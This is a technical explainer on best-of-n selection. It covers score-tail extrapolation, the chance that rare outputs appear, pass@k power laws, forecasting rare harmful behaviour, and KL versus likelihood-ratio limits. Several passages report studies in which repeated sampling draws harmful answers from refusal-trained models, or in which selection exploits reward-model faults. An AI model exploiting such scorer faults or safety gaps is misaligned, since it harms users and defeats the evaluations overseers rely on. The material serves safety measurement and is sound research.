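Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the prediction error is at most a constant times the sum of √(ln N / m) and 0.9^N, where N is the number of draws and m is the number of sampled scores. The second term is negligible beyond about N = 100. The first grows slowly, rising by only 41% when N goes from a thousand to a million. Extrapolating far beyond the sample therefore loses little accuracy, but the bound applies only if the tail is exactly Gaussian throughout, as the proof assumes.

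They don't report how far predicted best-of-n scores were from measured ones, so their evidence for the method is indirect. They used it to choose which of several partial answers should get more completions, and compared this with choosing the partial answer whose completions had the highest average score. With 500 completions per problem, the winning scores summed to 91.2 across the 30 AIME problems, against 61.5 for choosing by average. This shows that the predictions help rank partial answers, which is easier than predicting a top score accurately. In the main experiments, with a budget of 1,000 completions, each prediction used only 65 scores, so the top tenth was six or seven scores. A standard deviation estimated from so few can easily be off by a third. Anyone with several thousand scores can check the method directly by fitting the tail to a small part of them and comparing its predictions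 with the exact best-of-n averages from the rest.

A tail measured on one prompt may also not carry over to another. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tail separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 answers each, and found wide variation. They rescaled rewards to between 0 and 1 and modelled the fraction of answers within a distance u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). A large κ, which they call a "heavy tail", therefore means that many answers score near the ceiling. The gap between the top score and the ceiling shrinks in proportion to n^(−κ). Doubling n halves the gap if κ = 1 but reduces it by only 7% if κ = 0.1, so the top score can grow slowly even when scores have a ceiling. Their version of the Hill estimator uses the top √n scores, which is 32 out of 1,024. They warn that it is noisy below 50 samples and can be inaccurate when the scores have several peaks.

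Even an accurate description of the score tail is a poor guide to where selection goes wrong. Gui and colleagues tested whether the spread of the upper scores could identify which of 65 combinations of task and reward model gave more correct answers when n was limited. The spread ranked a combination that benefited above one that didn't only 35.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the uncertainty range included 50%. Scores combine true value with error, and a long tail can come from either. Gui and colleagues therefore recommend making the log-survival plot from the scores of incorrect answers alone, which requires checking which answers are correct.

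## Counting the samples a rare output needs

The tail of the score distribution determines how high the winner scores, but someone choosing n often wants to know how likely the samples are to include a particular kind of output, such as a correct proof or a nonsense answer that the reward model overrates. For a given n, this depends only on the event probability p, the chance that a single draw is of that kind.

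If a single draw lands in the class with probability p, then n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), so the chance of a hit depends almost entirely on np, the average number of hits.

| Number of draws | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 0.01/p | 1% |
| 0.1/p | 9.5% |
| 0.69/p | 50% |
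| 1/p | 63% |
| 2/p | 86% |
| 3/p | 95% |
| 4.6/p | 99% |

If each draw hits with probability p, someone who keeps drawing until the first hit needs 1/p draws on average. To see why, call the average w. The first draw counts as one, and with probability 1 − p it misses and the search starts over, so w = 1 + (1 − p)w, which gives w = 1/p. Past misses don't reduce the average number of draws still needed. If p is known to be one in a thousand, someone who has already missed 1,000 times still needs another 1,000 draws on average.

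The earlier formula for the top score is the special case where the class consists of all outputs that score above s. Then p = 1 − F(s), and the chance of at least one hit is 1 − F(s)^n.

### A limit that holds for every scorer

Best-of-n selection can return an output from a class only if at least one of the n draws belongs to it. If each draw has probability p of belonging to the class, the chance of returning such an output is at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. This limit holds whether the reward model is accurate, broken, or designed to favour the class. Selection reaches 1 − (1 − p)^n when the reward model ranks every member of the class above all other outputs. By the same argument, selection can increase any output's probability under the generator by at most a factor of n.

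The simpler limit, np, holds even if the draws depend on one another, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. The exact formula requires independent draws. Suppose a generator chooses among 100 equally likely outputs, one of which is bad. A hundred independent draws include the bad one 63% of the time, but a hundred draws without repeats always include it. In both cases np is 1, so the simpler limit holds.

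If each sample has probability p of being bad, keeping n below ε/p is enough to keep the chance of returning a bad output below ε. For example, if one output in 100,000 triggers a fault in the reward model and the user will tolerate such an output in one of every 1,000 answers, n can be as high as 100.

For a class the user wants, the same formula gives an upper bound on the success rate, and the actual rate can be much lower. Success requires that the n draws include a correct answer and that the scorer rank a correct answer first, and Yano and colleagues model these requirements separately. The number k of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, and for each k the scorer has some chance of ranking a correct one first. With a perfect checker, that chance is 1 whenever k is at least 1, so the failure rate falls like e^(−np). With an imperfect reward model, the failure rate can fall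 much more slowly, roughly as a power of n when scores are Gaussian.

Suppose one answer in 100 is correct, and the reward model's scores are Gaussian with the same spread for correct and incorrect answers, but correct answers average one standard deviation higher. With 300 draws, 95% of batches contain a correct answer, but a correct answer has the top score in only about 11% of them. With 30,000 draws, practically every batch contains a correct answer, but one has the top score only about 29% of the time.

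*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured a similar gap for the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. When the final answer was chosen by majority vote or with a reward model, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

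### Single texts and classes of texts

The 1/p rule can seem to conflict with the fact that every draw returns some text. If a language model writes 200 tokens and gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of 0.9^200, or about 7 in 10 billion. By the rule, it should take over a billion draws to produce that text, and most long texts are at least this improbable.

The rule gives the chance of hitting a class specified independently of the draws, so it is consistent with individual draws being very improbable. Any particular hand of 13 cards has a probability of one in 635 billion, but every deal of bridge produces four such hands. Someone who writes down a hand before the deal will almost certainly not see it. Calculating a hand's probability after seeing it reveals nothing surprising about the deal, because any other hand would have been just as improbable.

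The relevant p is the total probability of all texts in the class. If there are a million ways to word a correct answer and the model writes each with probability one in 100 million, then 1% of its answers are correct, and 100 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one. Similarly, a bad answer can be likely to appear among the samples even if each individual wording of it is very improbable.

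Likewise, the probability of one in 10^582 is only for the exact high-scoring sequence that Kwa and colleagues found by search. Best-of-n selection could do the same damage with any sequence that scores as high. The total probability of all such sequences must be larger, though nobody has measured by how much.

A useful class is one that a person can describe before seeing the draws, such as programs that pass a set of tests or answers over 5,000 words. An odd winner that someone notices while reading a hundred outputs is harder to judge. The reader would also have noticed many other oddities, so the probability of this one understates how likely it was that something odd would turn up. The simplest remedy is to define the class from the odd winner and count how many fresh draws fall into it.

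### Estimating p

If m draws produce h hits, the natural estimate of p is h/m, with a relative error of about 1/√h. Ten hits give an error of about 32%, and a hundred give 10%.

If m draws produce no hits, they give only the upper limit on p of about 3/m from the previous section. A class with p = 3/m would be missing from all m draws only 5% of the time. Best-of-n selection could therefore return the unseen class in up to about 3n/m of its runs. After 5,000 draws without a hit, the limit for best-of-100 is still 6%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 300,000 draws without a hit.

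No number of misses can show that p is zero. Brown and colleagues had the Pythia family of language models make 10,000 attempts at each problem in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and none of the models solved any. For each problem, p could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or so low that no feasible number of draws would be likely to produce a solution.

Large samples can also expose classes of output that small tests miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, choosing the most likely token at each step, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74.0% produced at least one. For Qwen2.5-7B,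 the share rose from the same 1.6% to 63.9%, so two models that look equally safe on one answer can have different rates of rare failures.

These counts depend on another model that judges whether each answer is harmful, and the judge's mistakes matter more as the event becomes rarer. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests after 10,000 samples per request, even if no answer was harmful. Anyone estimating a very small p this way needs to check the flagged answers by hand, which is usually feasible because there are few of them.

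Angell and colleagues also reduce the number of samples with importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered model that produces harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. Suppose harmful answers have probability one in 10,000 under the original model and one in ten under the altered model. Then 500 draws from the altered model give about 50 harmful answers, while 500 from the original would usually give none. The average weight of those 50 answers is about 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. In their tests, the method matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough for probabilities near one in 10,000.

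The altered model must be able to produce all the important members of the class. If it rarely writes some harmful answers that the original model writes comparatively often, most estimates will be too low, but an occasional hit with an enormous weight will make one far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that this failure can occur even when the altered model produces many hits.

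### Estimating p without seeing the event

Some events are too rare to find even by drawing many samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fed random strings of tokens to small models of one, two and four layers and asked how often each model's top prediction for the next token would be a chosen one. The randomness in their setup comes from the input, whereas in best-of-n selection the prompt is fixed and the output varies, but the difficulty is the same. Unless n is enormous, n samples will usually contain zero hits whether the probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

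They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion runs per model and type of input. They then gave each estimation method a budget of only 65,536 runs and compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the chosen token, then corrects for having looked in favourable places.
- Activation extrapolation records the model's internal state on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to those states, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token. It never needs an input that actually does so.

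The main extrapolation method splits each internal state into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Importance sampling did best, followed by extrapolation and then direct sampling.

Wu and Hilton still see a need for extrapolation because searching for an input that produces a rare output can be infeasible even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. But treating the function's output as random gives a good estimate of the chosen output's probability.

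Parulekar and Liu (2026) revisited the same test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that the ranking of the methods depends on how errors are counted. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and estimated a probability of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had used the known probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before comparing them, which removed the zeros, but in a real application the true probabilities would be unknown. Extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

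The paper's own method, multilevel splitting, breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, it could estimate a probability of one in a billion using nine steps, with one in ten simulated states passing each step. It was less biased than extrapolation, and it had the lowest loss on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate.

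In best-of-n selection, overestimating p and underestimating it rarely do equal harm. An underestimate makes the permitted n, ε/p, too large when the class is unwanted, and an overestimate leads to too few draws when the user wants the class. The measurements call for some caution. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so even its reference value is uncertain by about half. The experiments also involve predicting a single token from very small models, which is far from estimating how often a large model writes a long answer of a certain kind.

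### One answer and a million answers

The limit np applies to a single use of best-of-n selection. A service that gives Q answers, each the best of n, makes Qn draws, and an average of Qnp of them fall in the bad class.

Suppose the probability p of a bad output is one in a million and n is 100. The chance that any particular answer is bad is then at most one in 10,000. If the service gives a million answers a day, it makes 100 million draws, and about 100 of those are bad. If the scorer prefers bad outputs, almost all of these are selected, so users see about 100 a day. If the scorer treats them like any other output, users see about one a day, the same as without selection. If it ranks them last, users see practically none.

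Angell and colleagues give the same example without best-of-n selection. With a million queries a day and a probability of one in a million per query, the model produces one harmful answer a day on average. They also approximate the daily chance of at least one harmful answer as np, which gives 100% here, but the approximation works only when np is well below 1. The actual chance is 63%.

Counting only the winners assumes that rejected drafts are harmless, which is reasonable for text that nobody reads. But if the scorer has to run each draft, as with programs that operate on real files, a bad draft can do damage before selection rejects it, so all 100 million draws matter.

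In practice, p also differs between prompts, so the average chance of a hit rises more slowly with n than the average p suggests. In an extreme case, one prompt in 100 always produces the class and the other 99 never do. The average p is 1%, but the average chance of at least one hit is 1% for every n.

### Why average coverage follows a power law

Researchers usually study this variation on tasks where a correct answer is the rare output. Coverage, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k draws is correct, averaged over tasks. If a model makes N attempts at a task and c are correct, the standard estimate for that task is 1 − C(N−c, k)/C(N, k), the chance that k attempts chosen at random from the N include a correct one. With two correct answers in 10,000 attempts, the estimate of pass@1,000 is 19%.

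Brown and colleagues measured how coverage grows with the number of attempts. The last column of the table below shows what coverage would be if every task had the average p.

| Model and tasks | Coverage with one attempt | Coverage with many attempts | If every task had the same p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 | 86% |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 | Practically 100% |
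| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite (real software issues) | 15.9% | 56% with 250 | Practically 100% |

Repeated sampling helped a great deal, but much less than it would have if every task had the same success probability p. Brown and colleagues found that coverage, the share of tasks solved by at least one of k attempts, often fits exp(a·k^b), where a and b are negative constants. The negative logarithm of coverage therefore falls as a power of k. When coverage is high, this negative logarithm is close to the share of tasks still unsolved.

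This happens even though each task's failure rate, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, because the unsolved share is an average of many such exponentials with different values of p.

Suppose p varies between tasks according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range 0 to 1 whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1−p)^(β−1). To find the unsolved share after k attempts, multiply this density by (1−p)^k and integrate over p. The multiplication only replaces β with β + k, so the integral is again a Beta integral, and dividing by the original normalizing constant gives

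unsolved share = Γ(α+β)·Γ(β+k) / (Γ(β)·Γ(α+β+k)).

For large k, Γ(β+k)/Γ(α+β+k) is close to k^(−α), so the unsolved share falls as a power law in k with exponent −α. If α and β are both 1, every value of p is equally common and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k+1).

The next table compares tasks where α = 0.5 and β = 1, which gives an average p of one third, with tasks that all have p equal to one third.

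| Attempts | Unsolved share when p varies | Unsolved share when every p is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 27% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 8.8% | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | Practically zero |

The 1/p rule explains the pattern. After k attempts, the model has probably solved most tasks with p well above 1/k, and the unsolved ones mostly have p near or below 1/k. With these values of α and β, the share of tasks with p below 1/k is exactly k^(−0.5), so making a hundred times as many attempts leaves a tenth as many tasks unsolved.

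Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove that the power law does not depend on the Beta distribution. Under mild conditions, the negative logarithm of average coverage falls as k^(−b) if and only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). They tested this explanation on Brown and colleagues' data for Pythia models attempting 128 MATH problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the average across problems followed a power law. The success rates were also concentrated near zero in the way the explanation requires.

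In a study of repeated attempts to make models break their safety rules, Llama 3 8B was an exception, failing faster than any power law would predict. Every prompt in that test succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of prompts with very small p to slow the average down.

The same reasoning gives a better way to predict coverage. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the success rates of individual tasks, treating a task with no success in m attempts as having an unknown success rate below 1/m, then use the fitted distribution to calculate average coverage for any k. In simulations with a known power law, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to average coverage. It matched the line fit's accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times fewer samples.

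Future gains may be harder to predict on real tasks than on simulated ones, because they depend on the part of the distribution below 1/m, which nobody has observed. If some of the unsolved tasks are practically impossible for the model, as CodeContests tasks may be for Pythia, coverage will level off below 100%, and a power law fitted to the earlier gains will overestimate later ones.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

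When the rare output is harmful, the prompts with the highest p matter most. A small test is unlikely to include the worst prompts that a model will receive from millions of users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how high p will be for those prompts.

One method estimates, for each test prompt, the probability p that a single answer shows the behaviour. This estimate is useful even if no sampled answer shows it. The method converts each p to the score −ln(−ln p), which rises with p, and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores on a log-survival plot of prompts rather than outputs. Extending the line to rarer prompts assumes that the scores have an exponential tail.

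If the line continues, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has p = 0.0001 and the worst of 1,000 has p = 0.001. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. At that rate, p would be about 0.006 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 0.02 for the worst of 100,000. At p = 0.02, best-of-100 selection with a scorer that favours harmful answers would usually return a harmful answer.

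Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 test prompts and compared them with results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000 in tests of misuse, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured probability. Across all their settings for the worst prompt, 72% were that close. The average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of roughly 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by far more than a factor of ten. Fitting a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts gave a larger average error, about 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten scores.

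Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but ignores other sentences with the same content. In a smaller test that sampled full answers and checked them for the relevant content, forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were off by an average factor of about 1.5. Those probabilities were large enough to measure by repeated sampling, so the task was probably easier.

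Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer across all prompts shows the behaviour. This chance can be high even when no prompt has a high p, just as a deployment with a million answers can produce a harmful one every day.

The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. People seeking harmful answers will change their prompts after seeing what works, and ordinary users can shift the distribution without meaning to. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a request, even without trying to get around the model's training, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. A value of p measured for one wording of a request can therefore be badly wrong for another.

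## Measuring how far selection has moved the output distribution

The limit np applies to one class of outputs at a time. Two measures describe how far selection has moved the whole distribution, and both follow from the quantile law. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an output is after selection than under the generator. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected outputs, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

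### From the quantile law to the two measures

The quantile of a random draw has density 1, and the quantile of the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The likelihood ratio for an output at quantile u is therefore n·u^(n−1). This ratio is highest at u = 1, where it equals n, so selection never makes any output more than n times as probable.

Selection makes most outputs less probable. With n = 1,000, an output that scores above 99% of the generator's outputs becomes about 23 times rarer, because the ratio of its probability after selection to its probability before is 1,000 × 0.99^999, or 0.044.

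The KL divergence is the average of ln n + (n−1) ln u over winners. Integration by parts gives the average of ln u under the density n·u^(n−1) as −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

For large n, the KL divergence is close to ln n − 1. Exponentiating it gives a typical likelihood ratio for a winner (the geometric mean), about n/e.

| n | KL divergence, in nats | Typical likelihood ratio of a winner | Share of the generator's outputs that become more probable |
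|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.9 | 37% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 24 | 6.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 368 | 0.69% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 22,000 | 0.018% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 368,000 | 0.0014% |

OpenAI uses the KL divergence to measure how much optimization a method has applied. The reason is clearest when someone redraws until an output falls in a chosen class of probability p. Every output in the class becomes 1/p times as probable, so the KL divergence is ln(1/p). That is 6.9 nats for a class with probability one in a thousand, compared with about 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000, whose winners often rank below the top thousandth of outputs.

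Beyond small n, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats of divergence, so best-of-n selection needs a great many draws to reach a large divergence. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true value began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to reach 10 nats.

### When outputs repeat

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that ln n − (n−1)/n is an upper bound on the divergence, and that the true value can be far lower. Many papers quoted the formula as the exact value.

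The derivation above treats every quantile as a different output. But if the generator writes one particular text a fifth of the time, that text covers a fifth of the quantile range, and selection can't favour the upper part of that range over the lower part. Selection returns a text covering the range from a to b with probability b^n − a^n, so its likelihood ratio is (b^n − a^n)/(b − a), the average of n·u^(n−1) over the range. Averaging lowers the KL divergence and can't raise the ratio above n, so the likelihood-ratio limit still holds.

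Beirami and colleagues illustrate the error with a generator that writes 0 or 1 with equal probability and a score that prefers 1. Best-of-n selection returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability 1/2^n. For n = 4, it returns 1 with probability 15/16, which is 1.875 times the original probability, and 0 with probability 1/16, which is 0.125 times the original. The KL divergence is 15/16 × ln 1.875 + 1/16 × ln 0.125, or 0.46 nats.

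| n | True KL divergence | ln n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.685 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 5.91 |

The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693, because at that point selection always returns 1 and further draws can't change the output distribution. In general, if the generator gives the top-scoring output probability p, the divergence levels off at ln(1/p) once n is far above 1/p. The formula's value keeps rising with n, so its error grows like ln(np).

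Tied scores between different texts also limit the divergence if the user picks among them at random. For example, if the score is pass or fail and 1% of outputs pass, the divergence can't exceed ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, even if the generator never repeats a text.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula's error is at most 2n(n−1) times the chance that two independent draws are identical. This bound is four times the average number of matching pairs in a batch, so the formula is accurate if a batch almost never contains duplicates. The bound is very loose, however. For 10,000 equally likely outputs and n = 100, it allows an error of 2 nats, while the actual error is about four millionths of a nat. The formula usually works well as long as n times the probability of the winning text is small.

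Long answers normally meet this condition, but short factual ones often don't. Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was already loose at about n = 20 when Google's language model Gemma 9B answered "What is the capital of France?"

A divergence that has levelled off can start rising again. In another of their examples, the generator has five possible outputs. The best has probability one in 10,000, and the other four are about equally likely. At n = 100, selection nearly always returns the second-best output, and the divergence is 1.4 nats, about ln 4. It is only 1.8 at n = 1,000 but reaches 5.7 at n = 10,000 and 9.2 at n = 100,000, as selection finds the rare output more often. Someone who saw the divergence settle near 1.4 might wrongly conclude that more draws would make no difference.

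### A better estimate, and the win rate

The estimator that Beirami and colleagues propose uses ε, the generator's probability of writing the winning text. A language model provides this number as the product of its token probabilities. The estimator treats the winner as if it were the top-scoring output, covering the quantiles from 1 − ε to 1. It applies the smooth formula below that range and the exact ratio within it:

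(1−ε)^n · [ln n + (n−1) ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)^n] · ln([1 − (1−ε)^n]/ε).

This estimate is close to the old formula when nε is small and close to ln(1/ε) when nε is large. In the two-output example with n = 10, the true divergence is 0.685, while the estimate gives 0.687 and the old formula gives 1.40. The user averages the estimate over several batches, and Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the expected value of this average is never below the true divergence. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases, but they have no proof.

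The average estimate can take many batches to settle. In the five-output example with n = 1,000, about nine batches in ten give an estimate of 1.39 and one in ten gives 5.91. The average over many batches approaches the correct value of 1.82, but there is a 37% chance that ten batches all give 1.39.

The same paper gives an upper limit on the win rate, which is the chance that the winner scores higher than a fresh draw from the generator, counting a tie as half a win. Without ties, the win rate equals the winner's mean quantile, n/(n+1), and ties can only lower it. In the two-output example it never exceeds 75%, because half of fresh draws are also 1s, and the winner can at best tie with those.

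The win rate soon stops being informative as n grows. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it rises only from 99.0% to 99.9%, while the KL divergence rises from 3.6 to 5.9 nats. Like the quantile law, the win rate doesn't depend on how good the reward model is.

### The largest score gain a divergence allows

If the generator's scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, any method that shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of K can raise the average score by at most σ√(2K). This holds even for methods that retrain the generator.

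*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a short proof. Write P for the new distribution and Q for the generator's. For any function f of the output, the average of f under P, minus K, equals the average under P of ln(e^f · Q/P). By Jensen's inequality this is at most the logarithm of the average of e^f · Q/P under P, which is at most the logarithm of the average of e^f under Q. So

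average of f under P ≤ K + ln(average of e^f under Q).

Now let f be t times the amount by which the score exceeds the generator's mean, for any positive t. For Gaussian scores, the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2,

and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This is the argument behind the bound √(2 ln n), with K in place of ln n. Since K is below ln n, the result is tighter.

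| n | Ceiling, √(2K) | Actual gain of best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 4.47 | 4.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.06 | 4.86 |

A method reaches the ceiling if and only if it shifts the whole bell curve upward without changing its shape. Best-of-n selection already gets over 90% of the way to the ceiling, so a better method can add little to the average proxy score for a given divergence. Mroueh (2024) points out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that no better algorithm can break the ceiling. The ceiling can rise only if the generator's scores have a heavier tail.

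The ceiling also holds for lighter tails, provided σ is large enough that the average of e^(t × deviation) is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for every t. For scores that aren't Gaussian, this σ can be much larger than the standard deviation. Suppose one output in 10,000 passes a test, and a pass scores 1 and a fail 0. The standard deviation is 0.01, and using it as σ with K = ln 10,000 would wrongly limit the gain to 0.043. Best-of-100,000 selection almost always finds a pass, so its gain is practically 1. The smallest σ that satisfies the condition is about 0.23, which correctly puts the ceiling at 1.

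For somewhat heavier tails, such as an exponential one, Mroueh adds a term proportional to K to the ceiling on the gain. For exponential scores with mean 1, the ceiling is √(2K) + K. At n = 1,000 this is 9.3, while the actual gain is 6.5.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a method can raise the average score by any amount with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, by giving a little extra probability to outputs with enormous scores. Take the Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and minimum 1, whose mean is 2. One output in 100 million scores above 10,000, and those outputs average 20,000. Raising their total probability to one in a thousand lifts the overall mean from 2 to about 22, with a KL divergence of only 0.011 nats.

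Best-of-n selection can't make that trade, because it would have to make the outputs 100,000 times as probable. Best-of-2 uses 0.19 nats, about 18 times as much, but raises the mean only to 2.67.

### Equal divergence, unequal reach

The KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when the ratio is very large on some outputs, if it is near 1 on the rest. This matters most for rare classes of output.

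Suppose a class of faulty outputs has probability p = one in a million under the generator. Best-of-1,000 selection returns one at most 0.1% of the time, and its KL divergence is 5.91 nats. Now suppose someone retrains the model so that it writes a faulty output with probability q, and writes all other outputs in the same proportions as before. Its KL divergence from the original generator is

q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

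For q = 0.478, the first term is 0.478 × ln 478,000 = 0.478 × 13.08 = 6.25. The second is 0.522 × ln 0.522 = −0.34. The sum is 5.91 nats, the same as for best-of-1,000, but the retrained model writes a faulty output 48% of the time. This is also the highest rate possible at 5.91 nats, since any other way of reaching the same q has a higher divergence.

| Probability of the class under the generator | Best-of-1,000 returns it at most | Another method with 5.91 nats could return it up to |
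|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 63% of the time | 90% of the time |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 48% |
| One in a billion | One in a million | 32% |
| One in a trillion | One in a billion | 23% |

Under best-of-n selection, once np is small, making a class a thousand times rarer in the generator's output also makes its largest possible share after selection about a thousand times smaller. Under a KL limit, that share falls very slowly as p decreases, roughly as (K + 0.69)/ln(1/p). To guarantee that a class makes up less than 1% of outputs, p must be below one in 100,000 under best-of-1,000, and below about 10^−259 under a KL limit of 5.91 nats.

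A small divergence can still allow a large increase in the probability of a rare class. Raising a class's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, a factor of 10,000, requires a divergence of 0.08 nats. Best-of-2 selection has more than twice that divergence but can at most double the probability of any class.

Whether a trained model would use its divergence this way depends on the scores. Reinforcement learning often maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal result multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If all ordinary outputs had the same score, a faulty class with p = one in a million would reach 48% once its score exceeded theirs by 13.7β. Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking of the scores, so the size of that lead would not affect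 it.

If an output's mistaken score is only modestly higher than usual, producing that output more often raises the average score little for the divergence required. Kwa and colleagues calculate that a model would need a KL divergence of 13.35 nats to write their high-scoring random-looking sequence 1% of the time. This would raise the average score by only about 0.02, far less than ordinary selection achieves with the same divergence. A KL limit of 13.35 nats therefore permits the behaviour, but maximizing the score does not favour it.

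### Safety limits in KL and in likelihood ratio

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* describes a limit on divergence from a reference model as the consensus recipe against overoptimization. The 48% example shows why such a limit guarantees less than a limit on the likelihood ratio. If no single output is more than R times as probable as it was under the generator, then no class of outputs is either, because the probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its outputs. This includes classes that nobody has thought to test. A KL limit on its own doesn't cap how many times more probable a class can become.

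*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) draws this distinction for a model that might copy a protected work, comparing it with a "safe" model trained without access to the work. If the largest log ratio between the two models' output probabilities is limited, the chance of copying is at most a fixed multiple of the safe model's chance. Getting a similar bound from the KL divergence also requires assuming that the log ratio stays close to its average except with probability δ, and δ must be added to the bound.

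Under best-of-n selection, the log ratio averages about ln n − 1 and never exceeds ln n, so the KL divergence gives the largest ratio to within a factor of about e, as long as outputs don't repeat. In the retrained model, however, the log ratio is 13.08 for faulty outputs and −0.65 for the others, so its average of 5.91 describes neither group well.

An engineer who finds best-of-1,000 safe therefore can't assume that a model trained to the same 5.9 nats is also safe. The difference is larger if the 5.9-nat limit applies to the KL divergence averaged over prompts, as it often does. A model could then leave 99% of prompts unchanged and move 590 nats on the remaining 1%, whereas best-of-n's factor-of-n limit applies to each prompt separately.

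A strict limit on the likelihood ratio is hard to impose on a trained model, which is a good reason why KL is popular. If training makes each of 200 tokens in an answer 10% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 190 million times as probable, even though the change is not alarming. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also describes a uniform limit on the ratio as unlikely to hold for reasonable target models, because language models write increasingly long outputs.

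The paper instead uses the probability that an output of the new model has a ratio of at least some number M. It calls this probability "coverage", which is unrelated to pass@k. If a class of outputs has probability p under the generator, its probability under the new model is at most Mp plus the coverage. Someone with access to both models can estimate coverage by sampling from the new model and computing each output's ratio. If 3,000 sampled outputs to a prompt all have ratios below 1,000, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of the new model's outputs to that prompt have ratios of 1,000 or more. A class with a one-in-a-million probability under the generator can therefore make up at most about 0.2% of the new model's outputs to that prompt. If we knew only that the KL divergence was 5.9 nats, the limit would be 48%.

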